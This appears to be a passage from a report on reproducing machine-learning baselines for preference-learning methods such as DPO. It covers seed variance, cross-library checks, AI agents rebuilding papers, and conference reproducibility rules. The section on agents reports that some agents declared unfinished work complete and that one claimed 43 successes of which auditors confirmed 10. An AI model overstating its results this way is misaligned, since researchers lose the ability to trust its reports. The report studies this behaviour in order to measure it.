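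All of this treats 22.0 as exact. If it came from a single run that also varied with a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference between the two scores would be

$$\sqrt{0.9^2+\frac{0.9^2}{10}}\approx 0.94$$

even with ten new seeds. The 90% interval for the difference then runs from about −2.9 to +0.5 and no longer fits within 2 points. More new seeds wouldn't help, because even an unlimited number leaves an interval from −2.7 to +0.3. Only more runs of the original code could settle it.

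### A second library and the original authors

A reimplemented method can pass all the earlier tests and still lose a comparison because of a bug in its library, especially if the original paper used the same library. Running the same training job in a second library can expose such bugs. Limozin and colleagues found the DeepSpeed error by comparing OpenRLHF with verl. A full run isn't always necessary. If both libraries start from the same weights and process the same examples in the same order, with dropout turned off, their losses and gradient norms should match over the first few updates, apart from rounding differences.

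The second library has to be independent of the first. For example, Yuan and colleagues built HyPO as a small modification of TRL's DPO trainer, inside a codebase that uses TRL. A rerun in another library that borrows TRL's loss would repeat any mistake in that loss.

None of these checks can supply a detail that the paper leaves out, but its authors may remember it. Raff wrote to authors about 50 of the 255 papers in his study and received replies about 26. He counted a paper as unanswered only after writing to all of its authors.

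| Contact with the authors | Papers | Reproduced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| An author replied | 26 | 22 | 85% |
| Nobody replied | 24 | 1 | 4% |
| Raff did not contact them | 205 | 139 | 68% |

An email led to a successful reproduction in 22 of 50 cases, or 44%. The gap between the success rates with a reply (85%) and without one (4%) probably overstates how much the replies helped. Authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers, and Raff suggests that a reply may have motivated him to keep trying. But he often wrote to ask about missing or unclear details, and he almost never succeeded without an answer, so the replies very likely explain some of the gap.

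His evidence is also narrow. He did all the work himself, on papers published between 1984 and 2017, before language models were trained on preferences in the current way. He never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster, although he had access to one. Papers were easier to reproduce if they stated their hyperparameters, but not if their code had been released, so released code is not evidence that the written description is complete.

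Publishing the code and logs lets other people find errors that the team missed. Huang and colleagues released their code, trained models and training metrics, and reported their failed runs. For a baseline, the most useful records are the hand-test values, the score for each seed, the settings tried and the result of the attempt to match the original paper. Someone still has to look at these records, and the DeepSpeed fault remained for a year and a half after a user reported it publicly. This work now earns some academic credit, since NeurIPS invites papers that reproduce published claims, including those that only confirm them.

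### When the reproduction fails

If a reimplementation doesn't match the original result, the new code may contain an error, the paper may have omitted a detail, or the original result may have been partly luck. An error in the new code is the natural first explanation until the code has passed the hand test and a second library gives the same score.

After that, an omission in the paper becomes more likely. Raff did not record why each attempt failed, but he remembers the main reasons as unclear notation, missing steps, gradients he had to derive himself and unstated hyperparameters. He rarely suspected that a result was false. Released files sometimes reveal the problem, as for 7 of the 100 papers in *RECLAIM*, where a model card or configuration file gives a setting that differs from the paper's. If changing one unstated setting to a plausible value restores the score, the paper probably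 left something out, but a score recovered by searching over fifty combinations may be luck.

It is hard to prove that an original result was lucky, but a reimplementer can estimate how likely luck was to produce it. Suppose a method's true average across seeds is 20.0, with a standard deviation of 0.9, and the paper reports 22.0. A single run would reach 22.0 about 1% of the time, while the best of 20 runs would reach it about 23% of the time. The estimate therefore depends on the number of runs behind the original score, which few papers report.

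A single failed attempt to reproduce a result shouldn't be treated as conclusive. One of Raff's successful reproductions took four and a half years, with interruptions. If a baseline still doesn't match when the paper is due, researchers can report both the published score and their own, as Yu and colleagues did for GRPO, and say that the difference is unexplained.

### How well AI agents rebuild methods from papers

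AI agents can now do some of this work. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on rebuilding 20 papers from the 2024 ICML conference, including one on how DPO reduces toxic output, without seeing the authors' code. The original authors helped write a marking scheme for each paper, with 8,316 criteria in total, and a language model did the marking. Agents earned credit for writing the right code, running it, and obtaining results that agree with the paper.

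The best agent in the main test, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%, while people with or studying for a doctorate in machine learning reached 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts at each paper. Most models stopped early because they treated unfinished work as complete or a problem as unsolvable. The agents' final scripts had up to 12 hours to reproduce the results but ran for an average of 5.5 minutes.

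These scores are out of date, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review, found no later ones for this benchmark. In *RECLAIM*, the closest recent test, Salunkhe and colleagues took 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, set one target result and a tolerance for each, and ran each of four agents once per paper. An agent succeeded only if it obtained the result from an experiment it had run itself. A separate language model checked this using the logs, and its verdicts agreed fairly well with human graders'.

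| What the original authors released | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% |

The last row corresponds to rebuilding a baseline from its description. The four agents together succeeded in 13 of 132 such attempts. These rates aren't comparable with the *PaperBench* scores, which include credit for partial work. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the strongest current agents may well do better.

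They had a language model assign a main outcome to 372 of the 400 runs:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Ran the right experiment, but the score was outside the tolerance | 76 |
| Reproduced the result | 72 |
| Rebuilt the method but never checked it against the paper's numbers | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released file or model | 38 |
| Failed before producing any number | 31 |
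| Could not install or build the software | 24 |
| Never started an experiment | 13 |
| Repeated a number that came with the release | 9 |

Of the 63 runs with an unchecked rebuild, 38 were on papers without code. In the successful runs that had to rebuild something, the agents compared the new part with a figure from the paper before using much computing time on it. A shortage of computing time explains little of the failure, since unsuccessful runs used only 29% of their allowance on average. The 76 near misses are harder to interpret because nobody reproduced these papers by hand on the same machines, so the cause could be the agent's mistake, the seed or the hardware.

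Hugging Face organised a much larger and less controlled test in summer 2026. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people with coding agents examined 2,226 papers from ICML 2026 in 19 days. They worked claim by claim and kept a public logbook, following the instructions in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and counted 266 (12%) as fully reproduced. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so one agent's failure to reproduce a paper is weak evidence against it.

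### What cheaper reimplementation changes

In *RECLAIM*, a run cost about $12 and a confirmed reproduction $66. Most of those reproductions used the authors' code, so rebuilding a method from its description costs more, but probably still far less than the weeks of a graduate student's time that PPO might take. It is becoming harder to justify leaving out a rival method just because its authors released no code. A team can also afford to have two agents build the same method separately and compare their losses on the hand-test pair. If the losses differ, at least one version is wrong or the paper is ambiguous. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two copies of one model may misread a formula in the same way.

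Cheaper code doesn't reduce the cost of training with ten seeds, and GPU time already made up 78% of the spending in *RECLAIM*. An agent also can't look up a setting that the authors never wrote down. Starace and colleagues gave their agents clarifications from each paper's authors, which an ordinary user doesn't have.

Code can also look right without working. Code written by o1 scored 43.4% when Starace and colleagues marked only the code, but 24.4% with the same setup when they also marked whether it ran and matched the results. Across papers, the two kinds of score were only weakly correlated (r = 0.48). Someone who only reads the code could easily miss an IPO loss that sums over tokens instead of averaging, because it runs without errors and summing is correct in DPO.

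A reimplementation still needs checking even when an agent reports that it works. One agent in *RECLAIM* claimed 43 successes, but the auditor confirmed only 10 of its runs. The researcher should work out the hand-test values independently of the agent, since an agent that has misread the formula is likely to write a test that its own code passes.

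## What conferences, journals and laboratories ask authors to report

A results table doesn't show how thoroughly a team checked a rebuilt baseline, if at all, so what readers learn about those checks depends mostly on what the venue requires. Conferences now ask in some detail how authors got the results for their new method, but ask very little about how they ran the baselines.

### The NeurIPS checklist

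Every NeurIPS paper ends with a checklist of 16 questions. Authors answer yes, no or "N/A" and add a sentence or two of justification. NeurIPS rejects papers that omit the checklist without reviewing them. Reviewers see the answers, and NeurIPS publishes them with the accepted papers.

NeurIPS asks authors whether their paper contains everything needed to reproduce its main results, with or without code, and warns that reviewers will not take a "no" well. Authors who propose an algorithm should make clear how to reproduce it. NeurIPS encourages authors to release their code, but papers "cannot be rejected simply for not including code", unless the code is central to the contribution, as it is for a new open-source benchmark. Under its code policy, NeurIPS also accepts code that other people can't run, for example because it needs special hardware.

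Baselines come up once, in the guidelines for the question on code. Authors should provide scripts that reproduce the results for the new method and the baselines, and state which experiments, if any, the scripts omit and why. NeurIPS already counted baselines among a paper's main results in its 2022 checklist. However, authors may answer "no" to the question on code, so a paper can follow the rules without including any baseline scripts.

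Authors also have to describe their hyperparameters and how they chose them, and to give error bars or a significance test, at least for the main claims. They should say what the error bars capture and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. A single training run can satisfy the error-bar requirement, even though it doesn't show how much the score would vary with another seed. For example, a win rate of 22% on AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of prompts, so authors can report 22.0 ± 1.5 and describe it correctly.

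The question on computing resources is the closest to a request for a tuning budget. NeurIPS asks for the compute used in each run, an estimate of the total, and whether the project needed more compute than the reported experiments, for example for failed runs. But a total doesn't show how the compute was divided between methods. Suppose two teams each report 23 runs of 10 GPU-hours, or 230 GPU-hours in total. One team used 20 runs for its own method and 3 for an equally good baseline, while the other used 12 and 11. If every setting is an independent draw, as assumed earlier, the new method wins 87% of the time in the first team's comparison and 52% in the second's.

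In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) counts a paper as contemporaneous if it appeared online after 1 March 2026, about two months before the submission deadline. Reviewers shouldn't reject a submission because of how it compares with such work, although authors should still run the comparison where feasible. The rule treats preprints like published papers, and it applies whether or not the contemporaneous paper's code has been released.

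### ACL, ICLR, ICML and TMLR

ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the main conferences on language processing, asks for more of the information needed to compare a method with its baselines. It asks authors to describe their hyperparameter search and report its results, including those from searches that they stopped early or that didn't lead to the best score. It also asks them to name the dataset they used to choose the settings and say whether each score is from a single run, an average or the best of several seeds.

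They should also explain any changes to the packages they used and give the version numbers. Versions matter for results such as TRL's early IPO scores. NeurIPS also asks for versions, but in its question about licences, where authors may not think to list a training library.

Some of these questions go back to *Show Your Work*, the paper that proposed the expected-best-score curve. Its first author helped write the ACL checklist, which recommends that kind of curve as one way to summarise results. An earlier version, the *Reproducibility Checklist* that NAACL used in 2021, also asked for a validation score with every test score. But the current question about hyperparameter search doesn't mention baselines, so authors can answer "yes" even if they describe only the search for their own method.

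For its 2027 conference, whose papers were due in September 2026, ICLR strongly encourages but does not require a paragraph on reproducibility, which should only point to details elsewhere in the paper. The only statement it requires is about the use of AI.

ICML encourages authors to submit code and says that its "easy availability" will count in decisions. Missing code can therefore count against a paper at ICML, which NeurIPS rules out. ICML's reviewer instructions list inadequate reproducibility as a possible reason for rejection, but the form for ordinary papers has no question about how the authors ran their baselines.

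| Venue | Code | Hyperparameters | Repeated runs | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Encouraged; "no" is acceptable | Values and how authors chose them | Error bars or tests for the main claims | Per run and in total |
| ACL Rolling Review | Package versions and changes | Search, its results and best values | Single run, average or maximum | All experiments, including unreported ones |
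| ICML 2026 | Encouraged; counts in the decision | No specific question | No specific question | No specific question |
| ICLR 2027 | Encouraged | Optional pointer to details | Optional pointer to details | Optional pointer to details |

The *Acceptance Criteria* of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) consist of two questions: whether "accurate and convincing evidence" supports the claims, and whether some readers would be interested in the findings. If the evidence falls short, authors can run more experiments or narrow the claim. A team without code for an important competing method could therefore drop the words "state of the art" and say only that its method beat the team's own runs of DPO and SimPO.

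TMLR also tells reviewers not to reject work because it fails to set a new record, which removes one reason for choosing weak baselines. But its test for convincing evidence depends on a reviewer suspecting that something is wrong. The SFT scores in the LUFFY paper looked convincing until Limozin and colleagues reran the baseline.

### What authors can leave out about baselines

None of these venues specifically asks how many settings the authors tried for each baseline, who wrote the baseline's code, or whether its score is reported or reproduced. Chen and colleagues listed five times as many combinations for their own penalty as for plain DPO, which readers could see only because the paper included the search ranges.

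It is becoming harder to tell who wrote the code now that AI agents can reimplement methods. ACL Rolling Review asks whether authors used AI assistants for research, coding or writing, and ICLR's required statement may reveal similar information. NeurIPS asks authors to describe their use of a language model only if it is an important, original or non-standard part of the core method. A baseline isn't part of that method, so the rule, read literally, lets authors have an agent write every baseline from scratch without disclosing it.

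Even when a paper discloses that it reproduced some baselines, readers may not be able to tell which ones. In *Aligning by Misaligning*, Ye, Ding and colleagues (2025) propose a way to train models that match text with images, video or sound, and name 15 earlier methods as baselines. They write that they used "public checkpoints or our reproduction with recommended hyper-parameters" and refer readers to an appendix. This sentence alone doesn't show which scores depend on their own reproduction. The paper isn't about preference learning, but NeurIPS lets papers on any topic put such details in an appendix.

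Marking the source of each score would take one extra column in the results table. In Xiao and colleagues' table, that column would have shown whether they ran DPO and SimPO themselves or copied the scores that match those of Meng and colleagues.

Authors can also report which baselines they left out. Yuan and colleagues explain that they did not compare HyPO with RLHF methods that learn from fresh responses, because HyPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs. HyPO might have done worse in that comparison, given PPO's lead over DPO in the 2024 studies. But they state that their comparison covers only one family of methods, and their main claim is an improvement over DPO.

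### Whether checklists changed practice

NeurIPS first required a reproducibility checklist in 2019. About 75% of the papers accepted that year included code in their final versions, according to Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020). Hicsonmez and colleagues found training or test code for only 38% of NeurIPS papers from 2021. The lower figure probably reflects stricter counting rather than a sharp drop in code sharing. Hicsonmez and colleagues inspected what was in each repository, and a looser count would also include empty or unusable ones.

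The present NeurIPS checklist dates from 2021. Between 2021 and 2024, according to counts by Hicsonmez and colleagues, the share of papers with code rose by 13 percentage points at NeurIPS and at ICML, and by 4 points at ICLR. By 2024, ICML had guidelines based on the NeurIPS checklist, while ICLR relied on encouragement. Checklists could explain the difference, but the comparison is rough. NeurIPS and ICML may have been catching up, since ICLR started from a much higher level and was still slightly ahead of NeurIPS in 2024.

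Authors seem to comply poorly with the more detailed requests. In the audit by Pape and colleagues, most papers without a code link didn't name the program that ran the language model, which is the kind of detail ACL Rolling Review asks for. Voluntary rules may work no better. The *Reproducibility guidelines* of MIDL, a medical imaging conference, cite a finding by researchers at Umeå University that only 22% of the conference's papers were reproducible. The organisers blame unclear requirements and a lack of incentives, but the checklist they introduced in response is optional.

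None of these counts covers baselines separately, so they can't show whether authors provide the baseline scripts that NeurIPS asks for. The questions about settings may matter more than the one about code, since Raff found papers easier to reproduce when they stated their hyperparameters but not when they released code.

### Correcting a published comparison

Conferences leave little time for corrections. ICML lets authors revise an accepted paper until a deadline after the conference, and NeurIPS allows minor changes for a short period. For many of the affected papers, the DeepSpeed fault was probably still present when these periods ended.

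At ICLR, reviews are public, and anyone logged in to the reviewing site can comment on a submission under their own name before it is accepted. For the 2027 conference, this discussion runs from 29 October to 11 November 2026. The inventor of a method could use it to point out that a submission ran the method with the wrong β. But the inventor would have to notice the error within two weeks, among thousands of submissions, and area chairs don't have to agree.

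The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge is the oldest organised effort to test papers after publication. It grew from an experiment that Joelle Pineau started at ICLR in 2018 (NeurIPS, *MLRC 2026*, 2026). Participants picked a paper, tried to reproduce it and reported the results, often as part of a university course. The journal *ReScience* published the early reports, and TMLR took over in 2023. The challenge will become an official NeurIPS track in December 2026.

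Authors must first get their report accepted by TMLR, so it has to interest other researchers. For example, TMLR says reviewers could reject a class project that only reruns a paper's experiments, but a systematic study of how far a method's results generalize could qualify. A report that one DPO baseline is 4 points too low might therefore be correct but not publishable on its own. NeurIPS says that failures to reproduce a result are as valuable as confirmations, but its announcement describes no way of attaching a report to the original paper, so someone who copies a score from that paper may never see the report.

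Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, want conferences to publish criticism of earlier papers. They argue that peer review inevitably lets some misleading or wrong studies through, that conferences sometimes highlight them, and that the field has no robust way to correct them. They include a sample submission that criticises a paper chosen for a talk at ICLR 2025.

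Such a track would cover work that isn't a reproduction, like the audit of starting scores by Chandak and colleagues. A critic could also show, without running any experiments, that two papers print identical baseline scores. But critics can make mistakes, and some have a competing method to promote, so reviewers would need to check a critique as carefully as the original paper.

NeurIPS published the proposal in its 2025 position paper track, but no major conference appears to have adopted it as of October 2026. The new reproducibility track partly overlaps with the proposal. NeurIPS also lets authors label a submission as "Negative Results", though it warns that these papers must meet a high standard.

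Most corrections are much less formal. A user reports a problem in a repository, and the developers change the code. This is quick and helps everyone who installs the new version, but it doesn't change any published score. For example, Hugging Face reported in its release notes that it had fixed TRL's IPO loss, but didn't list the papers that had used the faulty version. Nobody keeps such a list, so to find out whether a paper is affected, a reader has to compare dates and version numbers, if the paper gives any.

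Hugging Face organised a mass reproduction of ICML 2026 papers with AlphaXiv, a site for discussing preprints, partly because many papers come without code. It asked participants to record simplifications and failures as well as results in a logbook, which falls between a bug report and a publication. Researchers can use these logbooks to see which details another person had to guess. The first 750 participants to join and apply could get $20 in computing credit, but that would not pay for many training runs of a preference-learning method.

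### The loss of Papers with Code

Papers with Code, a free website that linked papers to their code, joined Facebook AI in late 2019 and closed in 2025. It marked which repositories came from a paper's own authors, so users could tell official implementations from community ones.

In its 2026 rules, NeurIPS still refers authors to the site's guide for releasing research code, which is hosted separately on GitHub, and to its dataset pages for licence information. Without the site's labels, a researcher who finds three repositories for the same method has to use the owners' names, the paper and the documentation to work out which one is official. This makes it easier to run someone else's version by mistake and report its score as the original method's. It is unclear how often that happens, but authors can prevent the confusion by giving the exact repository and version for every baseline.

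### Alignment research outside peer review

Much research on aligning language models never goes through a conference. Laboratories publish it as technical reports or blog posts, and independent researchers often post it on sites such as the Alignment Forum. The authors don't have to fill in a checklist, and nobody has to review the work before it appears.

Forum posts and technical reports have some advantages. Objections appear directly below a forum post, and its author can correct an error the same day. Technical reports have no page limit, and some are more open than most conference papers. The Tülu 3 team, for instance, reported how many settings it had tried for each method.

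A laboratory can leave out any details it chooses, as DeepSeek did with parts of R1's training recipe. A conference could have asked for the missing details, but under rules like those of NeurIPS, it might have accepted an explanation of why they were missing.

Sometimes the most useful thing to report is the limits of a result. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of automated alignment researchers, AI systems that do alignment research on their own. The study compares them with 28 humans, but Anthropic does not treat the comparison as direct. A similar warning would help in many tables of preference-learning methods, which often list copied scores beside reproduced ones as if both came from the same experiment.

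To encourage authors to disclose limitations, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review both say they instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty about them. Authors may still doubt that reviewers will follow this instruction when the limitation is a missing comparison with the strongest rival method.

### Whether conferences should require code

The argument for requiring teams to release code is strongest for methods that later become baselines. The original team already has working code, and without it every other team has to rebuild the method. Released code also lets outsiders discover faults like the one in DeepSpeed, which no reader could have found from a paper's text.

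Opponents of requiring code object first to the work of cleaning it up, documenting it and answering questions about it. Most of this work would be wasted on papers that nobody builds on. A rule could reduce the burden by accepting untidy code and not requiring authors to support it. Readers could often use such code to check how a loss handles tokens or padding, though not to rerun the whole experiment.

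Security is a better reason for withholding models and data than for withholding a loss function. NeurIPS asks for safeguards when authors release models or datasets with a high risk of misuse, and a dataset of harmful responses might well qualify. The code for DPO, PPO and many of their variants is already public, so releasing one more variant would rarely help an attacker much. Exceptions may include a method designed to remove a model's safety training.

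The hardest objection to requiring code is that, while some company laboratories would release it, others might stop submitting to conferences and publish only their own reports, with fewer details and no reviewers. Hicsonmez and colleagues see little scientific value in papers too vague to rebuild a method from. Current rules can't show which effect would be larger, because the main conferences don't require code. The NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets is only a partial precedent. All required materials, including datasets and code, are due by the paper deadline, but the dataset or benchmark is often the contribution itself.

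Releasing code doesn't always make an industrial method reproducible. DNO depends on ratings from GPT-4 Turbo, so even with a complete repository, researchers couldn't reproduce the original results once OpenAI withdrew that model.

Sharing code confidentially with reviewers is a possible compromise. ICLR authors can post a link to their code that only reviewers and area chairs can see, and NeurIPS reviewers must keep submitted code confidential. Reviewers could then check whether a baseline used the right loss. But neither conference requires reviewers to open the files, and other researchers still can't run the method.

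A narrower rule would require code only for the baselines. A company may have commercial reasons to hide its new method, but these hardly apply to its version of a baseline such as DPO. If that version depends on an internal library, the company could still publish the settings it tried, the score for each seed and the loss on a small test pair. Reviewers could then judge whether the baselines were tested fairly, even without seeing the new method's code.
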